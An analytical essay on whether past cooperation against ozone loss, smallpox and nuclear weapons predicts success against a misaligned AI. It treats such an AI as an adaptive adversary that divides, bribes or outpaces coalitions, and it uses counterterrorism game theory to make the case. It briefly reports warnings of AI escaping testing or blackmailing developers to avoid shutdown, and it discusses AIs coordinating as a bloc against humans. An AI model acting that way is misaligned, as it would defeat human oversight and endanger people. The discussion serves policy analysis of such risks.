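# Passive Hazards, Adaptive Adversaries and What Past Global Cooperation Shows About AI

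## The precedents and the objection to them

Governments, firms and scientists have worked together several times against dangers that crossed borders. They phased out nearly all of the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, wiped out smallpox, and repaired the Y2K date bug in old software before the year 2000. Supporters of an international treaty on advanced AI often cite these cases, along with the treaties limiting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as evidence that humanity can cooperate when enough is at stake.

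Critics reply that the hazards in the famous cases, such as chemicals, could not react to attempts to ban them. An AI system with goals of its own might well know about such attempts, and it might set its opponents against each other, pay some of them not to join an agreement, or act before they reached one. If the critics are right, past successes are a much weaker guide to AI than they appear.

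### How advocates use the precedents

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), an opinion piece in TIME, makes the broadest appeal to history. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. They want governments to govern AI as they have governed other global risks, and the summary of their piece reads, "From nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, we have governed global risks before." These two examples are very different kinds of danger, because rival governments own nuclear weapons and make plans for them, while germs do not plan.

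In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, relies on the nuclear case alone. He argues that governments could police a ban because advanced AI, like a nuclear weapon, needs a large industrial process that outsiders can trace. One Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced chips, one Dutch company builds the machines for making them, and the data centers draw as much power as small cities. He answers doubts that the United States and China could agree by saying that people had the same doubts about nuclear nonproliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. Mutual fear of retaliation could explain that record at least as well as a treaty could. Miotti also writes that superintelligent systems, unlike nuclear weapons, would be agents pursuing their own objectives.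 That difference is the main reason to distrust the nuclear precedent.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, are more careful about how much support they claim from history. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, track AI chips and restrict some research. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

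A discussion of precedent accompanies each article. The preamble follows that of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, and the drafters cite the protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a technology before anyone has it. But they write that precedent shows "that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective", and they give separate reasons, often specific to AI, for expecting it to work.

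Scher and colleagues also aim for more than the NPT has achieved. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside that treaty, and most people still call it a success. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence, built by anyone, would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. That makes prevention a weakest-link problem, in which the outcome depends on whichever participant makes the least effort. The draft therefore provides for enforcement. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) lists measures against a state that builds superintelligence anyway, ranging from sanctions to narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities.

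In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the lead drafter, Scher (2025), cited the ozone treaty alongside arms control agreements. He said the comparison answers people who think regulating AI development is "totally crazy", but does not show that it would be easy. He then listed ways AI differs from the older cases. Private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. AI's benefits and dangers grow together, and much of the world does not yet see it as dangerous. Far more money is also at stake, since the market for ozone-destroying chemicals was around $10 billion and the chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. A market and a company's share value are different kinds of quantity, and Scher put the real gap at perhaps one and a half orders of magnitude. He also pointed out that a misaligned superintelligence would kill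 its owner along with everyone else, which is a reason for restraint that a bomb does not provide. His list does not include a threat that works against the treaty.

The objection that AI might resist is also missing from a longer list of objections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from the first years after the discovery of fission to the safety regulation of power plants. Hatz reports that critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private groups develop it, that experts disagree about its risks, and that it changes fast and unpredictably.

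Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that much of its use does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry, makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, and supplies warnings. One warning is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in the American lead and refused. A plan for AI that froze one country's advantage could well be rejected for the same reason. The objection about inert threats does not undermine lessons like this, because they concern how governments treat each other.

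The same goes for *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which borrows from nuclear deterrence. In its scheme, states hold back from a solo bid for AI dominance because each knows that its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. The opponents in nuclear deterrence did plan, but they were governments with cities to lose. The scheme is also a way of deterring governments, and what would deter the AI itself is a separate question.

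Cooperation did not come automatically even when the hazard was passive. The Option Space, a Substack newsletter on AI governance, compared several accidents and crises to see which produced international agreements. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 produced none, because the harm stayed inside the United States. Chernobyl, in 1986, led to two binding conventions within five months, largely because fallout crossed borders and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could draft the texts. The post lists five conditions for success: existing institutions, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, aligned political incentives and ready solutions. It concludes that an AI disaster may not readily lead to a treaty. As for attribution, the radiation from Chernobyl could not disguise its source, but the Soviet government tried to conceal the accident until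 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation.

### Three kinds of threat

The critics' complaint needs some definitions, and a block of flats can supply most of the examples.

Coordination means that parties who decide separately align their actions to get a result none of them could get alone. Tenants coordinate when they all treat their flats for bedbugs in the same week. Coordination can fail even when nobody disputes the problem, which is why Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count coordination failure among the factors that make every other AI risk more likely and more severe.

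A *passive hazard* is a threat that does not adapt to what people do about it. Ice on the front steps is one, since it melts when salted and cannot move elsewhere to avoid the salt. On a larger scale, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) uses the Greenland Ice Sheet to illustrate its statement that "our planetary commons cannot be negotiated with".

An *evolving hazard* changes under pressure but without foresight. If the tenants spray the same insecticide for years, the bedbugs that survive will breed a resistant population. The bedbugs do not plan this, nor do they hold back their resistance until the tenants run out of money.

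An *adaptive adversary* observes its opponents, anticipates them and changes its plan to defeat them. For example, a landlord who hears that his tenants are organizing a rent strike might tell half the building that the organizers have a private deal with him, offer two families a discount if they stay out, and serve the lead organizer with an eviction notice the day before the vote.

*Misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. For example, if its makers reward a customer-service bot for closing complaints, it may learn to close them without solving anything. Grey and Segerie stress that this can happen even when everyone involved has good intentions. The bot isn't much of an adversary, because it has no picture of the people who might retrain it and no plan for stopping them. A misaligned system becomes a threat like the landlord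 only if it can also model its opponents and plan around them, and the critics' case depends on that ability.

### The objection in premises

An early version of the objection appeared in an online forum argument about whether the NPT counts as a success of global cooperation. One commenter doubted that governments could have set up the treaty without Hiroshima, even with strong scientific evidence that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because both sides in the Cold War were determined to get nuclear weapons. The commenter then asked the others to imagine that "those nuclear weapons were intelligent and misaligned" and guessed, without any calculation, that the chance of catastrophe would then be well over 50 percent per year. The thought experiment is still a good one because it changes only whether the weapons have plans, and keeps the governments, their rivalry and the destructive power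 the same.

Spelled out, the objection runs like this:

1. Most of the famous successes of global cooperation were against passive hazards.
2. A misaligned AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be an adaptive adversary.
3. An adaptive adversary can do three things that a hazard cannot: split the coalition against it, buy off some of the members, and strike before the coalition is ready.
4. So the successes are weak evidence that a coalition would hold against such an AI.

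This argument gives us reason to doubt that the ozone treaty is much evidence either way about cooperation against an AI, but no reason to think such cooperation would fail. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that success requires a coalition to form, hold together and act in time, and that against a passive hazard each step has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones have gone well. The whole effort then succeeds about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If an adversary's interference lowers each chance to 60 percent, the effort succeeds about 22 percent of the time. A record of successes against passive hazards helps us estimate the 90 percent figures, but it contains almost no information about how far an adversary would lower them, which is what the two sides disagree about.

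The objection's premise about past successes can be checked against history, and it may be too simple. The Option Space recounts that the chemical industry lobbied successfully against ozone regulation for ten years. The ozone-destroying chemicals could not resist regulation, but the companies that sold them did. If the famous coalitions had to overcome human opponents, they are better evidence than the objection implies.

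The claim that a misaligned AI would be an adaptive adversary is harder to check. Some officials already support it. New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Experiments on existing systems can show whether they do such things and how well, but they can't establish how a much more capable system would behave. By the time anyone could observe that directly, the answer would be of little use.

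Treaty advocates can reply that their coalition would have no AI to fight. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, and the spoilers they worry about are humans, in countries outside the agreement and in secret state projects inside it. This reply seems right but incomplete. It makes the force of the objection depend on how far AI has developed when the coalition forms, and the advocates would still face adaptive adversaries, since a government running a covert project can also hide, bribe and divide.

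Evidence bears most directly on the claim about splitting, buying off and striking first. States, firms and armies have used these tactics against each other throughout recorded history, and researchers can study how often they worked and what stopped them. But the premise leaves out that an opponent with goals, unlike an ice sheet, might accept a deal or back down under threat. Facing an adversary instead of a hazard therefore adds options on both sides, and the premise assumes an answer to whether the balance favors the coalition.

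The final step of the objection is a judgment about relevance, and no single finding will prove or refute it. Scher and colleagues use precedent to show that states can ban a technology, inspect each other and punish violators, and the objection barely weakens that use. It does much more to weaken the hope that humanity will unite against a hostile AI because it has united before.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

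The same doubt applies to an argument in AI alignment theory that doesn't mention treaties. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, supposed that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. He credited Jessica Taylor with an argument that humans should then end up with at least 99 percent of the long-run future. Picture the humans as 99 groups, each starting with the same resources as the AI and just as good at turning them into influence. Nothing then sets the AI apart from any one group, so all 100 parties should expect equal shares of the future, and 99 of those shares go to humans. This assumes that the human groups can copy, or "steal", whatever strategy the AI uses. Christiano listed ways the assumption could fail, and the ninth is that AIs may coordinate better than people. Acting as one bloc could be a strategy that the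 human groups are unable to copy. Several AI systems that trusted each other could pool their resources and deal with the 99 human groups one at a time. To do the same, the groups would have to form their own bloc and keep it together while the AIs worked to break it. Past victories over passive hazards are evidence that people can form such a bloc, but much weaker evidence that they can hold it together under attack, which the human majority would need to do to turn its numbers into influence.

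## How a threat that responds differs from one that does not

The case against the old precedents assumes that a threat that reacts is harder to handle than one that does not. How much harder, and why, is partly a mathematical question, and much of the work on it comes from operations research, the study of how to use limited resources well. After the attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the American government had to divide money between protection against terrorism and protection against natural disasters, and operations researchers worked out how the two problems differ. Terrorists are much weaker than the governments they attack, which may not be true of a powerful misaligned AI, so the research is a better guide to how planning makes a threat harder to handle than to how dangerous an AI would be.

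### Two sites and ten units of defense

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out how to divide a limited budget among several sites when the risk comes from chance and when it comes from an opponent who wants to do harm. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most impact, while an opponent makes it better to spread the money so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

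In an example with invented numbers, a town has two warehouses and could lose 100 at site A and 80 at site B. It has 10 units of defense, each of which reduces the potential loss at its site by 10. A storm will hit one of the sites, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Each unit saves 7 on average at A (0.7 × 10) but only 3 at B, so the town should put all 10 units at A. The potential loss is then 0 at A and 80 at B, for an expected loss of 24 (0.3 × 80).

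If the threat is an arsonist who can see the defenses, the same plan is a bad one, because the arsonist goes to B and the town loses 80. The town does better by moving units from A to B until the arsonist could do equal damage at either site. With 6 units at A and 4 at B, the possible loss is 40 at A (100 − 60) and 40 at B (80 − 40). Moving one more unit in either direction would raise the possible loss at one site to 50, so 40 is the lowest maximum loss the town can guarantee.

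| Units at A and B | Expected loss from the storm | Loss from the arsonist |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 24 | 80 |
| 6 and 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 5.6 and 4.4 (in proportion to value) | 42 | 44 |

The last row shows a proportional split because many organizations divide defensive spending in proportion to some measure of size or value. Golany and colleagues point out that neither of their solutions matches this practice. In this example, the proportional split does slightly worse than the 6 and 4 split against both threats.

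Preparing for an opponent increases losses if none exists. Against a storm, the 6 and 4 split loses 16 more than putting everything at A. This matters for AI because people disagree about whether future systems will be adversaries. Suppose the town thinks it faces the arsonist with probability *q* and the storm otherwise. Putting everything at A has an expected loss of 24 + 56*q*, while the split loses 40 either way, so the split is better once *q* is above about 29 percent, even if the storm is still more likely.

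Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, found the same pattern in a more detailed model. They used estimates of potential terrorism losses in 47 American urban areas and a federal budget of $675 million, and left it uncertain whether the attacker would adapt to the defenses. Planning for an attacker who adapts generally led to lower expected losses than planning for one who does not, even when the attacker was considerably more likely not to adapt. However, they assumed that the government knows how an attacker who ignores the defenses would choose targets, and that the attacker and the government put the same value on each city.

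### Why a risk score can mislead

Risk analysts often estimate risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that this formula, which guides some decisions about protecting American infrastructure, can fail to direct money to where it reduces risk most.

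The two warehouses show one way this can happen. With no defenses in place, site A scores 70 (0.7 × 1 × 100) and site B scores 24 (0.3 × 1 × 80), so an analyst would protect A. That is correct for a storm, because the probability of 0.7 doesn't change whatever the town builds. With an arsonist, the analyst's mistake is to treat the probabilities as fixed when they depend partly on the analyst's own advice. Once the town has protected A, an arsonist has no reason to go there, so the probability of an attack drops to zero for A and rises to 1 for B.

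SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's alternative, a two-level calculation. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then picks the defense with the best outcome after that response. The town arrived at 6 and 4 this way.

### How hard the attacker tries

The arsonist decides only where to strike. Real opponents also decide how much effort to make, and Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, built a model of that decision. In the version with a single target, the defender spends *d* on protection against attack and *e* on protection against natural disaster, and the attacker puts in effort *a*. The two sides' utilities, meaning how well each does by its own lights, are:

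- Attacker: *P*(*a*, *d*) × *G* − cost of *a*
- Defender: −[*P*(*a*, *d*) + *Q*(*e*)] × *L* − cost of (*d* + *e*)

Here *P* is the probability that an attack damages the target, *Q* is the probability that a disaster does, *G* is what the attacker gains from the damage and *L* is what the defender loses. *P* rises with effort and falls with protection, and each extra unit of either has a smaller effect than the one before. (Adding *P* and *Q* slightly overstates the chance of damage, which does not matter when both are small.)

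In the defender's line, the disaster term, *Q*(*e*), depends only on what the defender spends, but the attack term also depends on *a*, the effort the attacker chooses after seeing *d*. Extra protection against attack therefore has a direct effect, which always makes damage less likely, and an indirect effect through the attacker's change of effort, which can help or hurt the defender.

Effort can go either way because protection changes two things at once. It makes an attack less likely to succeed, which is a reason to try harder if the prize is big enough, and it eventually makes effort such a poor investment that the attacker is better off doing something else. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, *P* = *a* / [10(*a* + *d* + *c*)], where *c* is how secure the target was to begin with, and each unit of effort costs the attacker 1. The attacker adds effort until one more unit would gain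 exactly what it costs, which gives

*a* = √[*G*(*d* + *c*)/10] − (*d* + *c*).

With *G* = 400 and *c* = 1, an unprotected target attracts 5.3 units of effort. Effort rises to a peak of 10 when the defender spends 9, then falls to 7.5 when the defender spends 21.5 and to zero when the defender spends 39.

A planner who treated the attacker like the weather would overestimate the benefit of protection. If the attacker's effort stayed at 5.3, spending 9 on protection would cut the probability of damage from 8.4 percent to 3.5 percent. Because the attacker responds, the probability falls only to 5 percent, so about a third of the expected improvement is lost. Zhuang and Bier's finding that enough protection eventually deters the attacker assumes that the chance of a successful attack approaches zero as spending on protection grows without limit.

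A defender can also deter an opponent who responds, which is impossible with a hazard such as a flood. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes current theoretical models as games in which the government chooses its measures and the terrorists then choose their attacks. Zhuang and Bier proved that the defender does at least as well by going first as when both sides choose without seeing the other's choice, provided that the attacker has a single best reply. They advise defenders to advertise their defenses, because an attacker who can see 39 units of protection does not attack.

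They also raise the idea of a contract in which the defender pays the attacker to give up. But other people could pose as attackers to collect the money, so the defender might have to insist that attackers surrender their weapons first. It is unclear whether anything comparable could work with a misaligned AI, since a copy of a program is easy to keep and hard to find.

### What hijackers did after metal detectors

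Airports provide the best-known test of whether attackers respond in this way. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before that, hijackings had averaged more than 16 per quarter worldwide.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for the effects of this and five other policies in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They combined two statistical methods. Vector autoregression predicts the number of each type of attack in a quarter from the recent numbers of every type, so it can detect one type rising as another falls. Intervention analysis adds a variable that switches on when a policy begins and estimates how much each count changed at that point.

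*Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that after airports introduced metal detectors, there were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve planes and 7 more assassinations. Diplomatic incidents and threats also fell, so the first three figures alone do not give the net change in attacks. In the long run, fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges but increased assassinations, as attackers waited for diplomats and soldiers to leave the compound.

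These estimates come from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so they may also reflect changes other than the detectors in early 1973. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven studies that evaluated a policy with even a moderately strong design. Averaging the findings on airport security gave 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, with no statistically significant effect overall. They caution against relying on the averages because the findings cover different periods and classify attacks differently. They also note that the seven studies often involved the same researchers working with similar data. A net count is also a crude measure because it gives an assassination and a hijacking equal weight.

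Other research suggests that substitution was only part of the explanation. Landes found in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking* that the authorities caught 15 percent of American hijackers in 1968, 60 percent in 1972 and all of them from 1973 to 1976, when the number of hijackings dropped substantially. *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, a later statistical study, likewise found that new attempts became less likely when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain. Many American hijackers of the period wanted to get to Cuba, and seizing an embassy would not have taken them there. Criminologists who study ordinary crime have often found that blocking one offense does not simply push offenders into another, and that protecting one place sometimes makes nearby places safer too.

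How readily attackers switch methods when one is blocked depends on what they want. Someone with a narrow goal and one way of reaching it may give up, while an organization that wants political concessions has many ways to apply pressure. A misaligned AI with a broad goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, would be more like the organization.

Some attackers also kept trying to get weapons past the detectors. Sandler describes them replacing metal guns with plastic ones and grenades with bottles of flammable liquid. An evolving hazard such as the bedbugs can beat a defense too, but that takes generations of survivors, whereas the attackers could get the idea from a news report.

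### When protecting one member endangers another

If attackers move elsewhere when one target becomes better protected, a country that protects itself can put its allies at risk. Sandler illustrates this with a game between two countries that face the same terrorists. A country that increases its protection gains 6, but both countries lose 4. The protecting country's loss covers the expense and the extra danger to its citizens abroad, while the other country's loss is the harm from attacks diverted to it.

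If only one country increases protection, it gains 2 (6 − 4) and its neighbor loses 4. If both do, each loses 2 (6 − 8), and if neither does, both stay at 0. Each country is better off protecting itself whatever the other does, so both do, and both end up worse off than if neither had. With passive hazards, one country's protection usually helps its neighbors. A country that vaccinates its children, for example, makes an outbreak less likely next door.

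By contrast, countries may do too little to attack the terrorists themselves. In Sandler's second game, each country that attacks the group adds 4 to both countries' payoffs and subtracts 6 from its own. A country acting alone ends up at −2 while its neighbor gets 4, so neither acts, although both would end up at 2 if they acted together. Against a common adversary, then, countries may spend too much on pushing the danger elsewhere and too little on removing it. Sandler adds that the incentives vary. For example, a country whose own people are not the targets may protect foreign visitors too little.

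Partial cooperation can make things worse. If governments share intelligence about which countries terrorists prefer to attack but do not coordinate their protection, the preferred targets will use the information to try even harder to deflect attacks onto other countries. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build an agreement in small steps, starting with information-sharing because it is the easiest part to accept.

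A single defender responsible for every site would take these side effects into account. In Bier's model in *Choosing What to Protect* (2005), the attacker sees the defenses, while the defender can only guess how much the attacker values each site. A site can be "too secure" if protecting it pushes attacks toward something more valuable, and the defender might then do better to waste money than to spend it on that site. Bier also suggests that occasional small attacks could be a sign that the defense is working, since they may have replaced larger ones. Separate defenders, each in charge of one site, have no reason to leave their own site a little weaker for the benefit of the rest.

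### Agreements that need every member

A single weak member of an international agreement can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the threat. Suppose that 190 states sign and each independently has a 99 percent chance of complying. If the threat is a pollutant whose harm is proportional to total emissions, and each state would otherwise emit the same amount, then on average 1.9 states cheat and the agreement loses only about 1 percent of its effect.

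Suppose the threat is an adversary that needs only one gap, such as a misaligned AI looking for a country where it can run on computers that nobody inspects. If each of 190 states independently has a 99 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99^190, or about 15 percent. The adversary therefore finds a gap about 85 percent of the time. To reduce that to 10 percent, each state would need about a 99.94 percent chance of complying.

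This is a weakest-link problem, and Scher and colleagues believe that preventing superintelligence is one too. In 1984 the Irish Republican Army narrowly failed to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in a Brighton hotel. It then described the same asymmetry in a letter that Sandler quotes: "we have only to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always".

Passive hazards can also be weakest-link problems. If several farmers each maintain a stretch of the dike around an island, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Eradicating smallpox was also a weakest-link problem, and it succeeded. The 85 percent in the example comes entirely from needing every state to comply, so a flood that needed one gap among 190 would get through just as often. Sandler compares terrorists who probe airports for the worst security to a virus that attacks the more vulnerable host. The comparison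 is fair up to a point, but a virus can't choose a well-protected host and then work to make it vulnerable.

An adversary can respond to an agreement by undermining it, and this matters most when the agreement looks strong. Suppose each of 190 states independently has a 99 percent chance of complying. The chance that at least one does not comply, leaving a gap, is then 85 percent. If only 10 of those states have the computing power that a dangerous AI would need, which is plausible given how few companies can make advanced chips, the chance of a gap among them is just under 10 percent. But if an adversary can reduce one of those 10 states' chance of complying to 50 percent, perhaps by paying its government, the chance of a gap rises to about 54 percent. Reducing the number of states that matter solves most of the problem when the hazard is passive, but it also gives an adversary a short list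 of governments to corrupt.

A gap defeats an agreement only if the adversary can use it before someone closes it, so the calculation is too pessimistic for agreements with quick inspection and enforcement. Treaties with little of either have a poor record. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism. Sandler blames loopholes that negotiators left in to attract signatures and the lack of a central body that could force states to comply. The 1990 study does not show how a well-enforced treaty would have done. Sandler thinks that neighbors with a shared local problem did better, as when France and Spain worked together against Basque terrorism.

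### How far the calculations carry

The 85 percent figure assumes that states comply or cheat independently. In practice they often cheat for the same reasons, such as a recession or the example of a large neighbor, so failures cluster. In the extreme case where all 190 states comply or cheat together, the chance of a gap is just 1 percent, but every state would then be cheating. Most treaties fall somewhere in between. Clustering does not necessarily make a treaty safer, because an adversary might spread doubt among many members at once.

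The figure also holds only if the adversary finds whatever gap exists. Searching takes time and money, and an adversary that could investigate only 20 of the 190 states, chosen at random, would find a gap about 18 percent of the time. Terrorists may be a poor model for AI here, because a system that could run many copies of itself might check all 190 states at once, although it would still need some way to act in the state where it found a gap.

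Zhuang and Bier assume that each side knows the other's goals, costs and chances of success, and they offer their results as qualitative insight, not as a way to set budgets. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call this kind of assumption unrealistic for counterterrorism, where both sides try to conceal information. In their method, the defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, including what the attacker believes about the defender, and uses these to estimate how likely each attack is. This reasoning about each other's beliefs could in principle go on forever, so the defender stops when it has no more information to add.

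Uncertainty of this kind affects both sides, and an adversary that misjudges the defenses may strike the wrong place or give up too soon. A defender facing terrorists can start from past attacks, public demands and captured documents. If the adversary were a misaligned AI more capable than any system yet built, the defender would have to start from the behavior of weaker systems and could not be sure that a stronger one would have the same goals.

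## Ozone, smallpox and Y2K re-examined

The critics' first premise is that the famous successes of global cooperation were against passive hazards. The hazards themselves were passive, but companies made money from ozone-destroying chemicals, and one of the governments that fought smallpox was also turning it into a weapon.

### How DuPont came to support a ban

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam because they were cheap and nontoxic. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and found that nearly all those ever released were still there. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and break down, releasing chlorine that turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is a catalyst, so the reaction does not use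 it up and one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and damage crops.

CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so no country could protect the ozone above it by acting alone. A country that tried would also lose business. When the United States phased out most CFC aerosols in the 1970s, European producers kept selling them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of how the chemical company DuPont influenced the ozone treaty, reports that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market as a result.

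DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Together with other chemical companies, it spent $3 million to $5 million on research into the ozone theory, while its representatives urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results. They warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. They promised that DuPont would stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

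The Option Space overstates the CFC industry's influence when it describes ten years of successful lobbying. The industry lost the fight over aerosols within a few years, partly because Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other companies followed. Its lobbying went better later. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed regulating other uses in 1980, DuPont helped set up a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the rules. Over the next few years, scientists cut their estimate of future ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont then stopped paying for research on substitutes.

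In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted such a large or rapid loss, and researchers disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began to check what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss under almost every set of assumptions they tried. One of them, Joe Steed, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. That September DuPont issued a statement supporting a United Nations protocol to limit emissions worldwide. The company estimated that substitutes could be sold in volume in about five years, given the right incentives.

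DuPont's executives said they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered too. The aerosol phaseout had left American factories with spare capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than ten years. The substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available, so the market depended on governments restricting CFCs. Buyers had little reason to fight the change, because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Both explanations can be true, since the evidence that worried DuPont's scientists also made regulation more likely, which made substitutes a better investment.

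The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by 2000. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so they could not profit by supplying members. Stronger evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone soon followed, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Developing countries were harder to persuade, because industrialized countries consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs and had caused most of the problem. In London in 1990, industrialized countries agreed to pay into a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes, and the members set 2000 as the deadline for ending CFC production. The protocol has since halted 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen,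 Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

Critics fear that an AI would divide its opponents and buy some of them off. The ozone coalition benefited from both tactics. The industry split because DuPont expected to profit from substitutes, European producers suspected that DuPont had a secret technical lead, and small producers had the most to lose. Maxwell and Briscoe advise regulators to look for more such alliances between "the green and the greedy". The fund also paid likely holdouts to join.

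The coalition's success may have depended on DuPont having CFC alternatives to sell. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on these alternatives began long before the treaty and made political action easier. A company without a profitable replacement has much less reason to change sides. The tobacco industry, for example, fought regulation for decades.

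### The factories that kept making CFC-11

Under the treaty, production of CFCs should have ended everywhere by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2013. They detected the rise using monitoring stations that had tracked the gas for decades. The network's first stations were in remote places, as MIT explains in its account of the search. The air that reaches a remote station is well mixed, which makes the station good for measuring the world's total emissions but bad for finding out who is responsible.

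Air samples from nearby stations in South Korea and Japan suggested that eastern China emitted about 7,000 metric tons more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The worldwide increase was between 11,000 and 17,000 tons a year. Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China* reports that at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide increase came from in and around two provinces, Shandong and Hebei. Old foam also leaks CFC-11 as it breaks down, but the increase was too large for that to be a likely explanation, according to Eos, an earth science magazine, so someone had probably started making the chemical again.

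The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, identified eight companies in four Chinese provinces that were using CFC-11 to make plastic foam, mostly for insulating buildings, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*. NRDC's *Chilling News* describes illegal users who "play cat and mouse with government inspectors". Stephen Montzka and colleagues found in a 2021 *Nature* paper that global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level by 2019. But the original tracing study had left part of the increase unexplained, which the Environmental Investigation Agency took as a sign that other regions had too few monitoring stations.

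The foam makers behaved like adaptive adversaries on a small scale, watching the inspectors and dodging them, but they could not keep the gas out of the air. The treaty's members also had time to respond, because each extra ton of CFC-11 does a little more damage and delays the ozone layer's recovery a little longer. About five years passed between the start of the new emissions and the first report of them. That delay was tolerable for a pollutant but would be far too long against an adversary that needs only one brief gap.

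### How smallpox ended

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. Eradicating it was a weakest-link problem, because travelers could carry the virus from the last infected country back to all the others. The Soviet Union, for example, had eliminated smallpox by 1936 but still recorded hundreds of imported cases a year in the 1950s.

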